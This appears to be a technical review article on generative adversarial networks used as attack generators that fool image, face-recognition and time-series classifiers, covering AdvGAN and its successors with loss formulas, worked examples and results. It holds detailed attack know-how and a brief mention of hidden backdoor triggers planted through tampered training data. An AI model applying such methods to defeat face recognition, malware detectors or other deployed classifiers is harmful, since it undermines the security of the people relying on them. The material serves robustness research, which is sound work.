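# Using generative adversarial networks to attack sensors, images and time series

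## Adversarial examples, GANs and why they were combined

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, usually by a change too small for a person to notice. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other until one of them can produce convincing imitations of real data. "Adversarial" refers to an attack on a model in the first term and to the competition between the two networks in the second. Since 2017 researchers have combined the two ideas in attack generators, which are neural networks that turn ordinary inputs or random noise into inputs that make another model err. The usual early targets were image classifiers. Later work targeted sensors, time-series classifiers and systems that interpret whole scenes.

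### What counts as an attack

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing that a small change to an image can change how a neural network classifies it. The model under attack is called the target model, written $f$ below. The attacker changes an input $x$, whose true class is $y$, into an altered version $x'$. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, $f(x') \neq y$, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a class $t$ that the attacker picked in advance, $f(x') = t$. The difference matters most when there are many similar classes. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) points out that an untargeted attack on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog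 for another.

An attacker who may change anything can simply swap the picture for a different one, so researchers set a perturbation budget, the largest change $\delta = x' - x$ that the attack may make. Two measures of size dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The $L_2$ norm is straight-line distance. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Suppose a grey image has four pixels, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), with values 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. An attack that changes them to 0.23, 0.47, 0.73 and 0.87 has an $L_\infty$ size of 0.03 and an $L_2$ size of 0.06. An attack that raises the first pixel to 0.26 and leaves the rest unchanged has size 0.06 on both measures. An $L_2$ budget of 0.06 allows both attacks, while an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.03 allows only the first.

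Budgets from two papers are comparable only if the norm, image size and pixel scale are the same. Changing every pixel by 0.03 gives an $L_2$ size of 0.06 on four pixels but 0.84 on the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test set. Kurakin and colleagues measure brightness from 0 to 255 and mostly stay within a budget of 16, which is about 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither norm tracks human vision very closely, and Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance measure does so perfectly.

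### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's architecture and weights and uses them for every input. The term "semi-white-box attack" comes from *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018). This kind of attack needs the architecture and weights only to train a generator, which then runs without them. A black-box attacker never sees the model's internals. They can send queries and study the outputs, or they can build a surrogate model that they can inspect and attack that instead, hoping the attack transfers, meaning that the same input also fools the target model.

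Papers define "black-box" differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, a survey by Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), uses the term only when the attacker sees just the predicted label, and calls an attack gray-box if it also uses the model's confidence scores. The wider sense of "black-box", which covers both cases, suits attack generators better because their training depends mainly on whether the attacker can compute gradients through the target model.

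### Searching one input at a time

Before attack generators, and alongside them ever since, attackers have used per-input attacks, which run a new search for each input. The cheapest takes a single step. Ordinary training computes a loss $J$, a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse, and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, holds the weights still and adjusts the input to raise the loss:

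$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Every pixel moves up or down by $\varepsilon$, so one step uses up the whole $L_\infty$ budget.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such a crude step works. If the model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, then moving each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. This shift grows with $n$, while the $L_\infty$ size of the input change stays at $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 0.1$, the shift is 0.78 for an MNIST digit and 268 for a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels. They hypothesise that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same argument to apply. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, FGSM pushed the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper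 network to 89.4%. A quarter of the brightness range is a large change, but nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digits.

Kurakin and colleagues' iterative FGSM repeats the step. Each round computes a new gradient, moves every pixel a little, and clips any pixel that has changed by more than the budget $\varepsilon$ back to that limit. At a budget of 16, their settings give 20 rounds. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) that works the same way but starts from a random point within the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points around each of five test images, and the final losses were close together for each image. They conjecture from this that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better, though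 they acknowledge that there could be isolated points with higher loss that gradient methods don't find.

Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round and looked for the smallest perturbation that reaches a chosen class $t$. Writing $Z_i$ for the target model's raw score for class $i$, their $L_2$ attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

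With $\kappa = 0$, the second term falls to zero once $t$ has the top score. A larger $\kappa$ requires a more confident mistake. The constant $c$ balances the two aims, and finding it takes a lot of computation. In their tests, they ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps each, a total of 200,000 steps per input, though a tenth of that usually worked nearly as well. The attack succeeded on every image they tried, including on networks with defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

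Stronger attacks take longer on time series too. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) attacked one type of network on 85 datasets. FGSM lowered its accuracy by 43.2% on average and the iterative version by 56.89%, but only FGSM was fast enough to alter a series in real time.

### The GAN game

A GAN consists of a generator $G$ and a discriminator $D$. The generator turns random noise $z$ into a sample $G(z)$, say an image. The discriminator receives a sample, which may be real or generated, and outputs the probability that it is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, wrote the contest as a single objective that one network minimises and the other maximises:

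$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_z \log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big).$$

The first term, an average over real samples, is high when the discriminator gives them a high probability of being real. The second, an average over noise inputs, is high when it gives generated samples a low probability. The generator affects only the second term, which it lowers by making samples that bring $D(G(z))$ closer to 1. Training alternates between the two networks, and the original experiments used one gradient step for each.

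For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of real samples and $p_g$ that of generated ones. For example, it outputs 0.75 where real data are three times as dense as generated data. The generator does best when $p_g$ equals $p_{\text{data}}$. The discriminator then outputs 0.5 everywhere, and the objective equals $-\log 4$, about $-1.39$.

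That result assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every stage. With real networks, the objective is nonconvex for the generator and nonconcave for the discriminator, so the classical conditions for global convergence fail, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. Early in training, the discriminator confidently rejects generated samples, so $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ is nearly flat and gives the generator little gradient to learn from. The generator is therefore usually trained to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. Mode collapse, where different noise inputs produce nearly the same output, is harder to fix. The 2014 paper warns of it and calls it "the Helvetica scenario".

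### Paying for the search once

A trained GAN generator makes each sample in one forward pass, a single run through its layers, without computing gradients. When a generator is trained to produce attacks, the search happens during training, so each later attack also takes only one forward pass. Xiao and colleagues found that producing 1,000 adversarial examples took more than three hours with optimisation, 0.06 seconds with FGSM and less than 0.01 seconds with AdvGAN, their own generator.

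Those times leave out the training of the generator. If training takes an hour, the generator saves time over optimisation after about 330 inputs, because optimisation takes at least 10.8 seconds per input. FGSM takes 0.00006 seconds per input, so the generator would have to process more than 60 million inputs to save time over it. Speed is therefore a good reason to choose a generator over optimisation but a poor reason to choose one over FGSM. The reason to choose one over FGSM has to be stronger attacks or being able to run without the target model.

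An attack generator can be trained without a discriminator, but it is then not a GAN, a distinction that method names in this field often obscure. Researchers add a discriminator because norms are a crude measure of how a perturbation looks. Two perturbations of equal $L_2$ size can look very different to a person, and a discriminator that has seen real images can penalise the one that looks wrong. The generator is then trained to produce output that the target model, whose weights stay fixed, misclassifies and that the discriminator, which continues to learn, accepts as real.

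Both kinds appeared in 2017. Hu and Tan's MalGAN used a GAN to alter malware's features so that it evaded detectors. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, used no discriminator and trained one network per target class. Their loss combined a distance term that keeps $x'$ near $x$ with a term that pulls the target model's output towards its original ranking of the classes, but with $t$ moved to the top. They called the attack white-box, but later terminology would class it as semi-white-box because the trained network needs no access to the target model. Weakening the distance term by a factor of ten raised one network's success on MNIST from 69.1% to 95.9% but made the digits visibly less faithful to the originals.

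The attack also worked less well on models it had not been trained against. A network that succeeded on 82.5% of digits against its own target succeeded on between 7.7% and 28.9% against four other classifiers, and on 15.7% against one with the same architecture but different starting weights. Training against three classifiers at once raised success to 34.7% and 64.1% on the two left out. An attacker whose target changes may therefore have to train the network again, and the break-even calculations above do not include this retraining.

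The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (January 2018) lists another attacker network, by Hayes and Danezis. The network cut a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, from 91.4% to 6.8%. AdvGAN followed in 2018 and generated adversarial images using a discriminator alongside the target model.

### Altering an input or making one

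Attackers use generators in two ways. AdvGAN takes a real input and outputs a perturbation, so the attack is $x' = x + G(x)$. The attacker can compare the result with the original and enforce a perturbation budget, which limits how much the input changes. The true class is normally not in doubt, because a picture of a cat with faint noise on it is still a picture of a cat. Other attacks synthesise the complete input from noise, $x' = G(z)$, as an ordinary GAN does. Without an original, a perturbation budget has no meaning, and someone has to check separately that the result shows what the attacker claims. Baluja and Fischer also tried an intermediate approach, in which the network redraws the whole of a real image. This version fooled an ImageNet classifier more often than the one that only added a perturbation, but it preserved less of the original picture.

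### Two ways to count success

Calling an input "adversarial" does not guarantee that it works. Kurakin and colleagues use the term for every image their methods produce, whether or not the model errs on it, so everything depends on how a paper counts. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker's stated goal is reached. The fooling rate is the share whose predicted label changes, whether or not the first prediction was right. Take ten photographs of cats, a classifier that gets eight of them right, and an attack whose target class is "dog":

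| Photographs | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | cat | dog |
| 4–5 | cat | fox |
| 6–8 | cat | cat |
| 9 | fox | cat |
| 10 | dog | fox |

Seven labels changed, so the fooling rate is 70%, but this includes photograph 9, where the attack corrected a mistake. If the goal is any wrong answer, the attack succeeded on photographs 1 to 5 and 10, a rate of 60%. However, the model had misclassified two of the ten before the attack. Among the eight it originally classified correctly, the rate is five in eight, or 62.5%. If the goal is the label "dog", the attack succeeded on three photographs. Baluja and Fischer leave out inputs that the model already assigns to the target class, which removes photograph 10 and gives three in nine, or 33%.

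The same attack can thus be reported as 70% or 33%, often depending on how a paper defines an adversarial example. Xiao and colleagues compare the new label with the true one, while Ismail Fawaz and colleagues compare it with the model's earlier prediction, which leads naturally to a fooling rate. An input made from noise has no earlier prediction, so only the attack success rate applies, and that rate is only as reliable as the label someone gave the synthetic input.

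## How AdvGAN trains an attack generator

Xiao and colleagues train AdvGAN's generator $G$ against a discriminator $D$ and a fixed target model $f$. The designs of $G$ and $D$ follow GAN research on image-to-image translation, which trains networks to turn one kind of picture into another, such as a sketch into a photograph.

### One training step

Training works through the images in batches of 128, and each step has five parts:

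1. The generator receives an image $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$ of the same dimensions.
2. Adding the two gives a candidate adversarial image, $x + G(x)$.
3. The discriminator scores both the candidate and the original for realism, while the target model classifies the candidate.
4. One update adjusts the discriminator's weights so that it separates originals from candidates better.
5. Another update adjusts the generator's weights so that its candidates come closer to fooling both other networks while the perturbation stays small.

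Updating the generator requires backpropagating gradients through the target model to the pixels of the candidate image, which is why the attack is semi-white-box. The target class $t$ appears in the loss but is not an input to the generator, so the attacker has to choose it before training.

Xiao and colleagues write the two updates as a single minimax problem. *AdvBiom* (Deb, Mistry and Parthe, 2023) describes the training loop for a face-recognition attack of nearly the same design. Each of its 200,000 iterations computes every loss on one batch of 32 faces, then updates the generator once and the discriminator once.

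### Three losses and their weights

The fooling loss measures how far the target model is from choosing class $t$. In principle it can be the same loss that trained the target model, with $t$ in place of the true class. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues used the score gap from Carlini and Wagner's attack with $\kappa = 0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x+G(x)) - Z_t(x+G(x)),\; 0\Big).$$

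Once $t$ has the top score, a more confident misclassification no longer lowers the generator's loss, so only the other two losses can change the perturbation.

The GAN loss is the objective of an ordinary GAN, with altered images in place of images made from noise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log\big(1 - D(x+G(x))\big).$$

The real images come from the true class of the attacked image, so an altered 3 should look like a 3, not just like any digit. *PAR-AdvGAN* (2025) prints this loss with the labels swapped, so $D$ is high for altered images, but the two networks still compete in the same way.

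The hinge loss charges only for the part of the perturbation's $L_2$ norm that exceeds a bound $c$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\big(0, \|G(x)\|_2 - c\big).$$

The full objective adds the three together, with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that the attacker chooses:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}.$$

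Because the discriminator appears only in the middle term, *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) can rewrite the contest between generator and discriminator as an ordinary attack. It finds the best discriminator for a given generator and includes that discriminator's output in the loss that the generator minimizes. Setting $\alpha$ to zero removes the discriminator and leaves the rest of the objective unchanged.

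Xiao and colleagues write the GAN loss with logarithms, but they trained with a least-squares version because earlier work had found it more stable. In the usual least-squares form, the discriminator is trained to output values close to 1 for original images and 0 for altered ones, and the generator minimises $(D(x+G(x)) - 1)^2$.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Early in training, the target class scores 3 below the leading class, the perturbation's norm exceeds its bound by 0.5, and the discriminator outputs 0.2 for the altered image. The fooling loss is then 3, the hinge loss is 0.5 and the generator's least-squares GAN loss is $(0.2 - 1)^2 = 0.64$. At a later step, the gap between the classes has shrunk to 1, but the discriminator's output has dropped to 0.05. The last column of the table shows a generator that adds no perturbation. The target class scores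 5 below the leading class, and the discriminator's best possible output is 0.5 because the original and altered images are identical.

| | Early step | Later step | No perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling loss | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Hinge loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Discriminator output | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Least-squares GAN loss | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Total with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 1$ | 4.14 | 2.40 | 5.25 |
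| Total with $\alpha = 10$, $\beta = 1$ | 9.90 | 10.53 | 7.50 |

With $\alpha = 1$, the later step improves the total because the gain in fooling outweighs the loss in realism, but with $\alpha = 10$ it makes the total worse. The 2 points gained on fooling equal the weighted loss of realism when $\alpha$ is about 7.6. At $\alpha = 10$, the best of the three generators is the one that leaves the images unchanged, so an attacker who sets the weight too high may end up with perfect copies of the originals.

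The example also shows how the least-squares loss avoids the weak gradient that ordinary GANs have when the discriminator scores a sample near 0. With $\log(1 - D)$, the slope with respect to the discriminator's raw score is $-D$, so its size would shrink from 0.2 to 0.05 as $D$ falls from 0.2 to 0.05. The least-squares slope is $2(D - 1)$, so its size grows from 1.6 to 1.9.

Deb and colleagues weight the fooling loss ten times as heavily as the GAN loss. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use a ratio of twenty to one in *Disruptive Attacks on Face Swapping via Low-Frequency Perceptual Perturbations*, where they alter photographs so that face-swapping software produces distorted results. These ratios don't carry over to AdvGAN because the losses have different scales. Deb and colleagues' fooling loss is a cosine similarity, which cannot exceed 1, while AdvGAN's is a gap between raw scores,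 which can be any size.

The limit on the perturbation matters at least as much as the weights. When Huang and colleagues raised the limit from 0.03 to 0.05, the share of face swaps they disrupted rose from 23.59% to 80.65%. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher the closer an image stays to the original, fell from 40.56 to 38.93. Raising the limit further to 0.06 increased the share of disrupted swaps only to 83.58% and lowered the ratio to 36.77.

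### How well the attack worked

Xiao and colleagues ran targeted attacks on three MNIST networks (A, B and C) and two CIFAR-10 networks. On a scale from 0 to 1, they let each pixel change by at most 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255, or about 0.03, on CIFAR-10.

| Target model | Data | Accuracy on unaltered images | AdvGAN's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | MNIST | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| B | MNIST | 99.2% | 97.1% |
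| C | MNIST | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| ResNet-32 | CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 94.7% |
| Wide ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 99.3% |

All five networks had ordinary training, and the attack was much less successful against networks trained to resist attacks. The limits on perturbation size are in the $L_\infty$ norm, but the hinge loss bounds the $L_2$ norm, so enforcing those limits requires an additional step, such as clipping.

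For larger pictures, Xiao and colleagues took 100 ImageNet-type photographs of 299 by 299 pixels from a 2017 attack competition and gave each a random wrong class as its target. With changes limited to 0.01 per pixel, the attack fooled Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, on all 100. The sample is small, so an attack that works 97% of the time would still succeed on all 100 photographs in about one in twenty such tests.

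High targeted success does not carry over to every task. Deb and colleagues trained their generator against FaceNet, a face-recognition network, and tested it on new photographs. It succeeded in 99.67% of attempts to stop FaceNet from recognising a person, but in 20.85% of attempts to pass as a particular other person. PGD, which runs a new search for every photograph, succeeded in 76.79% of impersonation attempts. A generator has to replace all those searches with one set of weights, which seems harder for impersonation, where each attempt has its own target face, than for pushing every digit towards the same class.

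#### Run time

Like Xiao and colleagues, later researchers found that a trained generator is faster than FGSM and far faster than attacks that take many steps per image. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack*, processed images one at a time on a single graphics card. AdvGAN was 5 to 10 times as fast as FGSM, depending on the target model, and 125 to 200 times as fast as PGD. It also used less than half as much memory as FGSM against every target, because it stores no gradients. It processed 60.9 images a second with ResNet18 as the target and 16.0 with DenseNet121, a slower network. A trained generator doesn't use the target model to make images, so these timings probably include classifying the altered images too. Deb and colleagues measured 0.01 seconds per face for their generator, 0.03 for FGSM and 11.74 for PGD.

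#### The human study

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether people could see the changes. They showed 50 online workers pairs of pictures from the ImageNet test, each pairing an original with its AdvGAN version, for two seconds per pair. The workers then chose the more realistic picture, with no time limit. They chose the AdvGAN version in 49.4% of 500 choices, and guessing would give about 50%. Xiao and colleagues report a margin of 1.96 percentage points, but a 95% margin for 500 independent choices would be about 4.4 points, so the result is compatible with a true rate from 45% to 54%.

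The workers evidently found the altered photographs about as realistic as the originals. It is unclear whether the discriminator is the reason, because a change of 0.01 is less than three brightness levels out of 255, and many kinds of noise that faint might pass the same test. The study did not test FGSM images or images from a generator trained without a discriminator. It also did not cover the MNIST attacks, whose limit was 30 times as large.

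### Is the discriminator needed?

Xiao and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see what changes, but they measured attack success, not appearance. All versions attacked MNIST within the limit of 0.3. A generator trained with the fooling loss and a plain penalty on the $L_2$ norm, much like Baluja and Fischer's, succeeded on 86.2% of inputs. Replacing the plain penalty with the hinge loss raised this to 91.1%, and the full objective with the discriminator reached 98.3%.

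The first gain arises because the hinge loss lets the generator use perturbations up to the bound without penalty, while a plain penalty keeps pulling them towards zero even when they are well within it. The second gain is more surprising, because the discriminator gives the generator another goal that competes with fooling the target model. If training without the discriminator had found the generator with the lowest possible value of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$, another generator could have a lower fooling loss on the same images only if it had a higher hinge loss, which means perturbations further over the bound. So either the version with the discriminator used larger perturbations, or training without it stopped short of the best generator, or the two differed in how well they carried over to new images. Xiao and colleagues give one success rate per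 version, without perturbation sizes or repeated runs, so we cannot tell which explanation is right. The ablation shows that AdvGAN attacked better with its discriminator in this set-up, but not whether its images looked better.

#### An attack generator without one

Lu and colleagues concluded that the discriminator is unnecessary. They argue that it makes altered images hard for another network to detect, but not necessarily for people, and that people won't notice a perturbation if it is small enough. They also argue that the competition between the generator and the discriminator makes training unstable.

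Their own generator, the Symmetric Saliency-based Auto-Encoder (SSAE), has one encoder and two decoders. One decoder outputs noise, capped at 0.1. The other outputs a map of values between 0 and 1 that marks which parts of the image matter for its label. Multiplying the two concentrates the noise on the main object and spares the background. The main loss acts on the target model's features, the list of numbers it computes just before choosing a class. For an original with features $u$ and an altered image with features $v$, the loss is

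$$1 + \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 2 when the features point the same way and 0 when they point in opposite directions. Two further terms, each with a weight of 0.0001, keep the length of the feature list steady and the map concentrated. The loss needs no labels, so the attack is untargeted.

Lu and colleagues compared SSAE with AdvGAN on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table shows the target models' accuracy. Lower accuracy after an attack means the attack was stronger.

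| Target model | CIFAR-10, no attack | AdvGAN | SSAE | Imagenette, no attack | AdvGAN | SSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 95.4% | 20.2% | 8.2% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 11.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 91.2% | 20.5% | 11.4% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 8.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 95.2% | 43.8% | 19.8% | 90.4% | 16.0% | 12.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 97.0% | 52.7% | 4.1% | 93.7% | 93.7% | 10.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 95.6% | 19.1% | 7.1% | 86.3% | 10.8% | 19.2% |

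SSAE was stronger in nine of the ten comparisons. On three Imagenette models, AdvGAN left accuracy unchanged to the last decimal, which Lu and colleagues read as evidence that GAN-based attacks are unstable. Their image-quality scores suggest that the generator had learned to make almost no changes in those three cases, since its altered images were closer to the originals than any other attack's. Instability could cause that, but so could a poor choice of weights, as in the last column of the worked example.

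PGD's results are another reason to doubt the tuning. In the same experiments, FGSM cut ResNet18's accuracy on Imagenette to 8.9%, while PGD, normally the stronger attack, left it at 78.4%. PGD's images were also much closer to the originals, so it evidently used only a small part of the perturbation it was allowed. AdvGAN may also have run at a fraction of its strength.

Even a well-tuned comparison would not isolate the effect of the discriminator, since SSAE also has a different architecture, a different fooling loss and the map. The results do show that a generator can attack strongly without a discriminator. It can also preserve image quality without one. On Market1501, a collection of pedestrian photographs, Lu and colleagues compared SSAE with an existing GAN-based attack on systems that recognise the same person across cameras. Measured by how often the top match was still correct,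 each attack was stronger against four of the eight systems. SSAE's images scored higher in all eight cases on structural similarity, a measure on which identical images score 1, with scores of 0.92 to 0.97 against 0.56 to 0.78. However, SSAE's perturbations were smaller, which would raise the score with or without a discriminator.

#### Removing it from the same system

Merrigan and Smeaton (2021), in *Using a GAN to Generate Adversarial Examples to Facial Image Recognition*, came closer to a direct test. They attacked a version of FaceNet with an adapted AdvGAN++, a successor of AdvGAN that feeds the target model's features to its generator. They then retrained the generator without the discriminator, keeping the same limit on pixel changes.

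| | With discriminator | Without discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the target model | 98% | 98% |
| Success against a different face recogniser | 99% | 97% |
| Success against the target model after blurring | 87% | 59% |
| Training time per pass through the data | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |

The paper's text gives one of the two 98% figures as 96%, but the difference is small either way. Training without the discriminator was also more stable and tolerated a learning rate ten times as high. The gap was much larger under blurring, a simple defence that smooths away fine noise. The version trained with the discriminator lost 11 points, while the other lost 39. The discriminator may discourage the fine noise that blurring removes, although the two versions' different learning rates could also have contributed.

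Merrigan and Smeaton also checked the discriminator and found that it gave every image a probability of about 0.5, altered or not. They infer that it had learned nothing and therefore gave the generator no useful training signal. But GAN theory also predicts 0.5 for every image when the generator's output is indistinguishable from real data. A new classifier trained to tell the altered images from the originals would distinguish between these explanations, because it could succeed only if the original discriminator had missed something. Merrigan and Smeaton report visible artefacts in the output of their more successful models, which supports their interpretation.

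#### More freedom, more need

When Merrigan and Smeaton allowed larger pixel changes, the results without a discriminator quickly got worse. That fits Lu and colleagues' argument, which depends on the perturbation being tiny. A strict limit rules out most ugly images by itself. Under a loose limit, the generator has many ways to fool the target model, and without a discriminator nothing steers it towards natural-looking images.

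Other ablations support the same conclusion, though their evidence varies in quality. Deb and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both found that faces looked worse without the discriminator, but they support this only with sample pictures. *Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning* (2022) reports measurements for a method that redraws the entire picture by adjusting the weights of an image generator, so no pixel limit keeps the result close to the original. Similarity in content between original and altered pictures averaged 91.6 with the full objective, 87.1 without the term that rewards faithful reconstruction and 71.0 without the discriminator's term.

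Text leaves even less room for small changes, since one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020) therefore train one discriminator for each class. They explain that, without this, human readers would usually not assign the generated text to its intended class. The discriminator protects the label as well as the style, because an attack does not fool the classifier if it changes the text's true label.

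In some tasks, the attack consists of imitating real data. *SpoC* (2019) describes a generator that makes synthetic images pass as photographs from a particular camera model. Without its discriminator, the generator fooled one camera classifier 48.13% of the time and three others less than 15% of the time. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) covers the related problem of designing hidden triggers that make a model misbehave after training on tampered data. Replacing the discriminator with an $L_\infty$ limit made this attack ineffective, probably because the generator exploited quirks of the helper network used in its training that had no effect on the target model.

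That shortcut would not hurt AdvGAN in the semi-white-box setting, where the network that guides training is also the victim, so it cannot explain the rise from 91.1% to 98.3%. It could matter when the two networks differ. When Merrigan and Smeaton removed the discriminator, their generator lost only two points against an unfamiliar face recogniser, which suggests that the shortcut is a risk only in some systems.

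## Getting many different attacks from one generator

An AdvGAN generator is trained to target a single class, so an attacker who wants to choose freely among ImageNet's 1,000 classes needs 1,000 generators. *CAG* (Phan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) estimates that storing them takes about 30 GB, or 30 MB per generator. *Once a MAN* (Han, Dong and colleagues) reports 120,000 training batches for each generator, which comes to 120 million for all 1,000.

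AdvGAN has no source of randomness, so it gives a particular photograph the same perturbation every time. Later designs let one generator aim for different target classes by taking the class as an input, written $G(x, t)$. To produce different perturbations for the same photograph and target, the generator also needs a noise vector $z$, as in an ordinary GAN, and training that encourages it to use $z$.

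### Giving the generator a target class

Han and colleagues' Multi-target Adversarial Network (MAN), from 2019, has an encoder that turns the image into a stack of feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing where certain patterns occur. The network then takes in the target class $t$ as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in position $t$ and zeros everywhere else. A decoder builds the adversarial image from the feature maps and this vector.

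Han and colleagues tried two ways of combining the vector with the feature maps. MANc expands the vector into one grid per class, stacks these grids with the feature maps and merges them all with a convolution. One of the added grids contains only ones and the others only zeros, so changing the target only changes the constant added to each merged map, except near the edges of the image. MANr sends the vector through a small network that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each feature map, then multiplies the map by that number.

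The loss has two terms and no discriminator:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}\big(f(G(x,t)),\, t\big) + \alpha \,\|x - G(x,t)\|_2.$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss with $t$ as the correct answer, and the second keeps the output close to the original. $G(x,t)$ is the complete altered image. During training, each image gets a random target, so the generator has to learn to change its output according to the target.

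On ImageNet, MAN reached its assigned target in 99.1% to 99.2% of attempts against VGG16 and 98.1% to 98.2% against ResNet-152. Han and colleagues tested 5,000 photographs with ten random targets each. They trained MAN on 280,000 batches of 32 images, an average of about 9,000 examples per class, compared with 3.84 million for a single-class generator. Most of what an attack generator learns must therefore be useful for many targets.

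In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues trained a single-target and a multi-target version of MANr for the same number of iterations and tested them on the same target class. The single-target version succeeded on 99.70% of images, and the multi-target version, which could handle nine more targets, succeeded on 99.16%. The multi-target version also transferred better to the three other networks in the test.

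#### A learned map for each class

Phan and colleagues' Content-aware Adversarial Attack Generator (CAG) also uses one generator and no discriminator, but it adds the class information at the start. It learns a grid of numbers, the same size as the image, for every class. The generator receives the photograph and the grids for the photograph's true class and the attack's target class.

CAG's generator also receives a class activation map, a heat map of the regions that led a classifier to the true class. The loss rewards altered images that are classified as the target class. It also penalises differences between the original image's map for its true class and the altered image's map for the target class, which keeps the perturbation on the main object. However, computing the original's map requires the image's true label and a classifier, so a CAG attacker still needs a classifier after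 training, unlike an AdvGAN attacker. Phan and colleagues used ResNet-18 for the maps in all their experiments, whichever network they were attacking.

The class grids were random at first. After 500 passes through CIFAR-10, the grids for similar classes, such as car and truck, horse and deer, or dog and cat, had moved close together. The generator had no information about which classes were alike, so it must have learned this from the target model's responses.

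CAG stores 30 MB of generator weights and 192 MB of class grids, which is consistent with 1,000 grids of 224 by 224 numbers. Each additional class adds 0.2 MB, instead of the 30 MB that another generator would need. MAN is smaller, as its 8.55 to 10.74 million parameters would take about 34 to 43 MB at four bytes each.

Phan and colleagues trained CAG against three ImageNet networks at once and compared it with GAP, an earlier generator that needs a separate copy for each target class. They lacked the resources to train 1,000 copies of GAP, so they trained copies for five random classes. On those classes, GAP with CAG's generator architecture had an average success rate of 98.09%, and CAG averaged 97.71%. Over all 1,000 classes, CAG averaged 97.14%. As with MAN, covering many targets lowered the success rate only slightly.

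CAG was also fast. It attacked 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with random targets in 1.44 seconds and succeeded on 97.29% of them. PGD took nearly 13 minutes and succeeded on 99.56%.

#### Comparing MAN and CAG

| | MAN | CAG |
|---|---|---|
| Targets covered on ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Form of the target | One-hot label mixed into the image features | Learned grid attached to the image |
| Needed for each attack | Image and target | Image, target, true class and heat map |
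| Storage | About 34 to 43 MB | 222 MB |
| Success against networks used in training | 98.1% to 99.2% | 96.6% to 97.8% |
| Networks attacked by one generator | One | Three |

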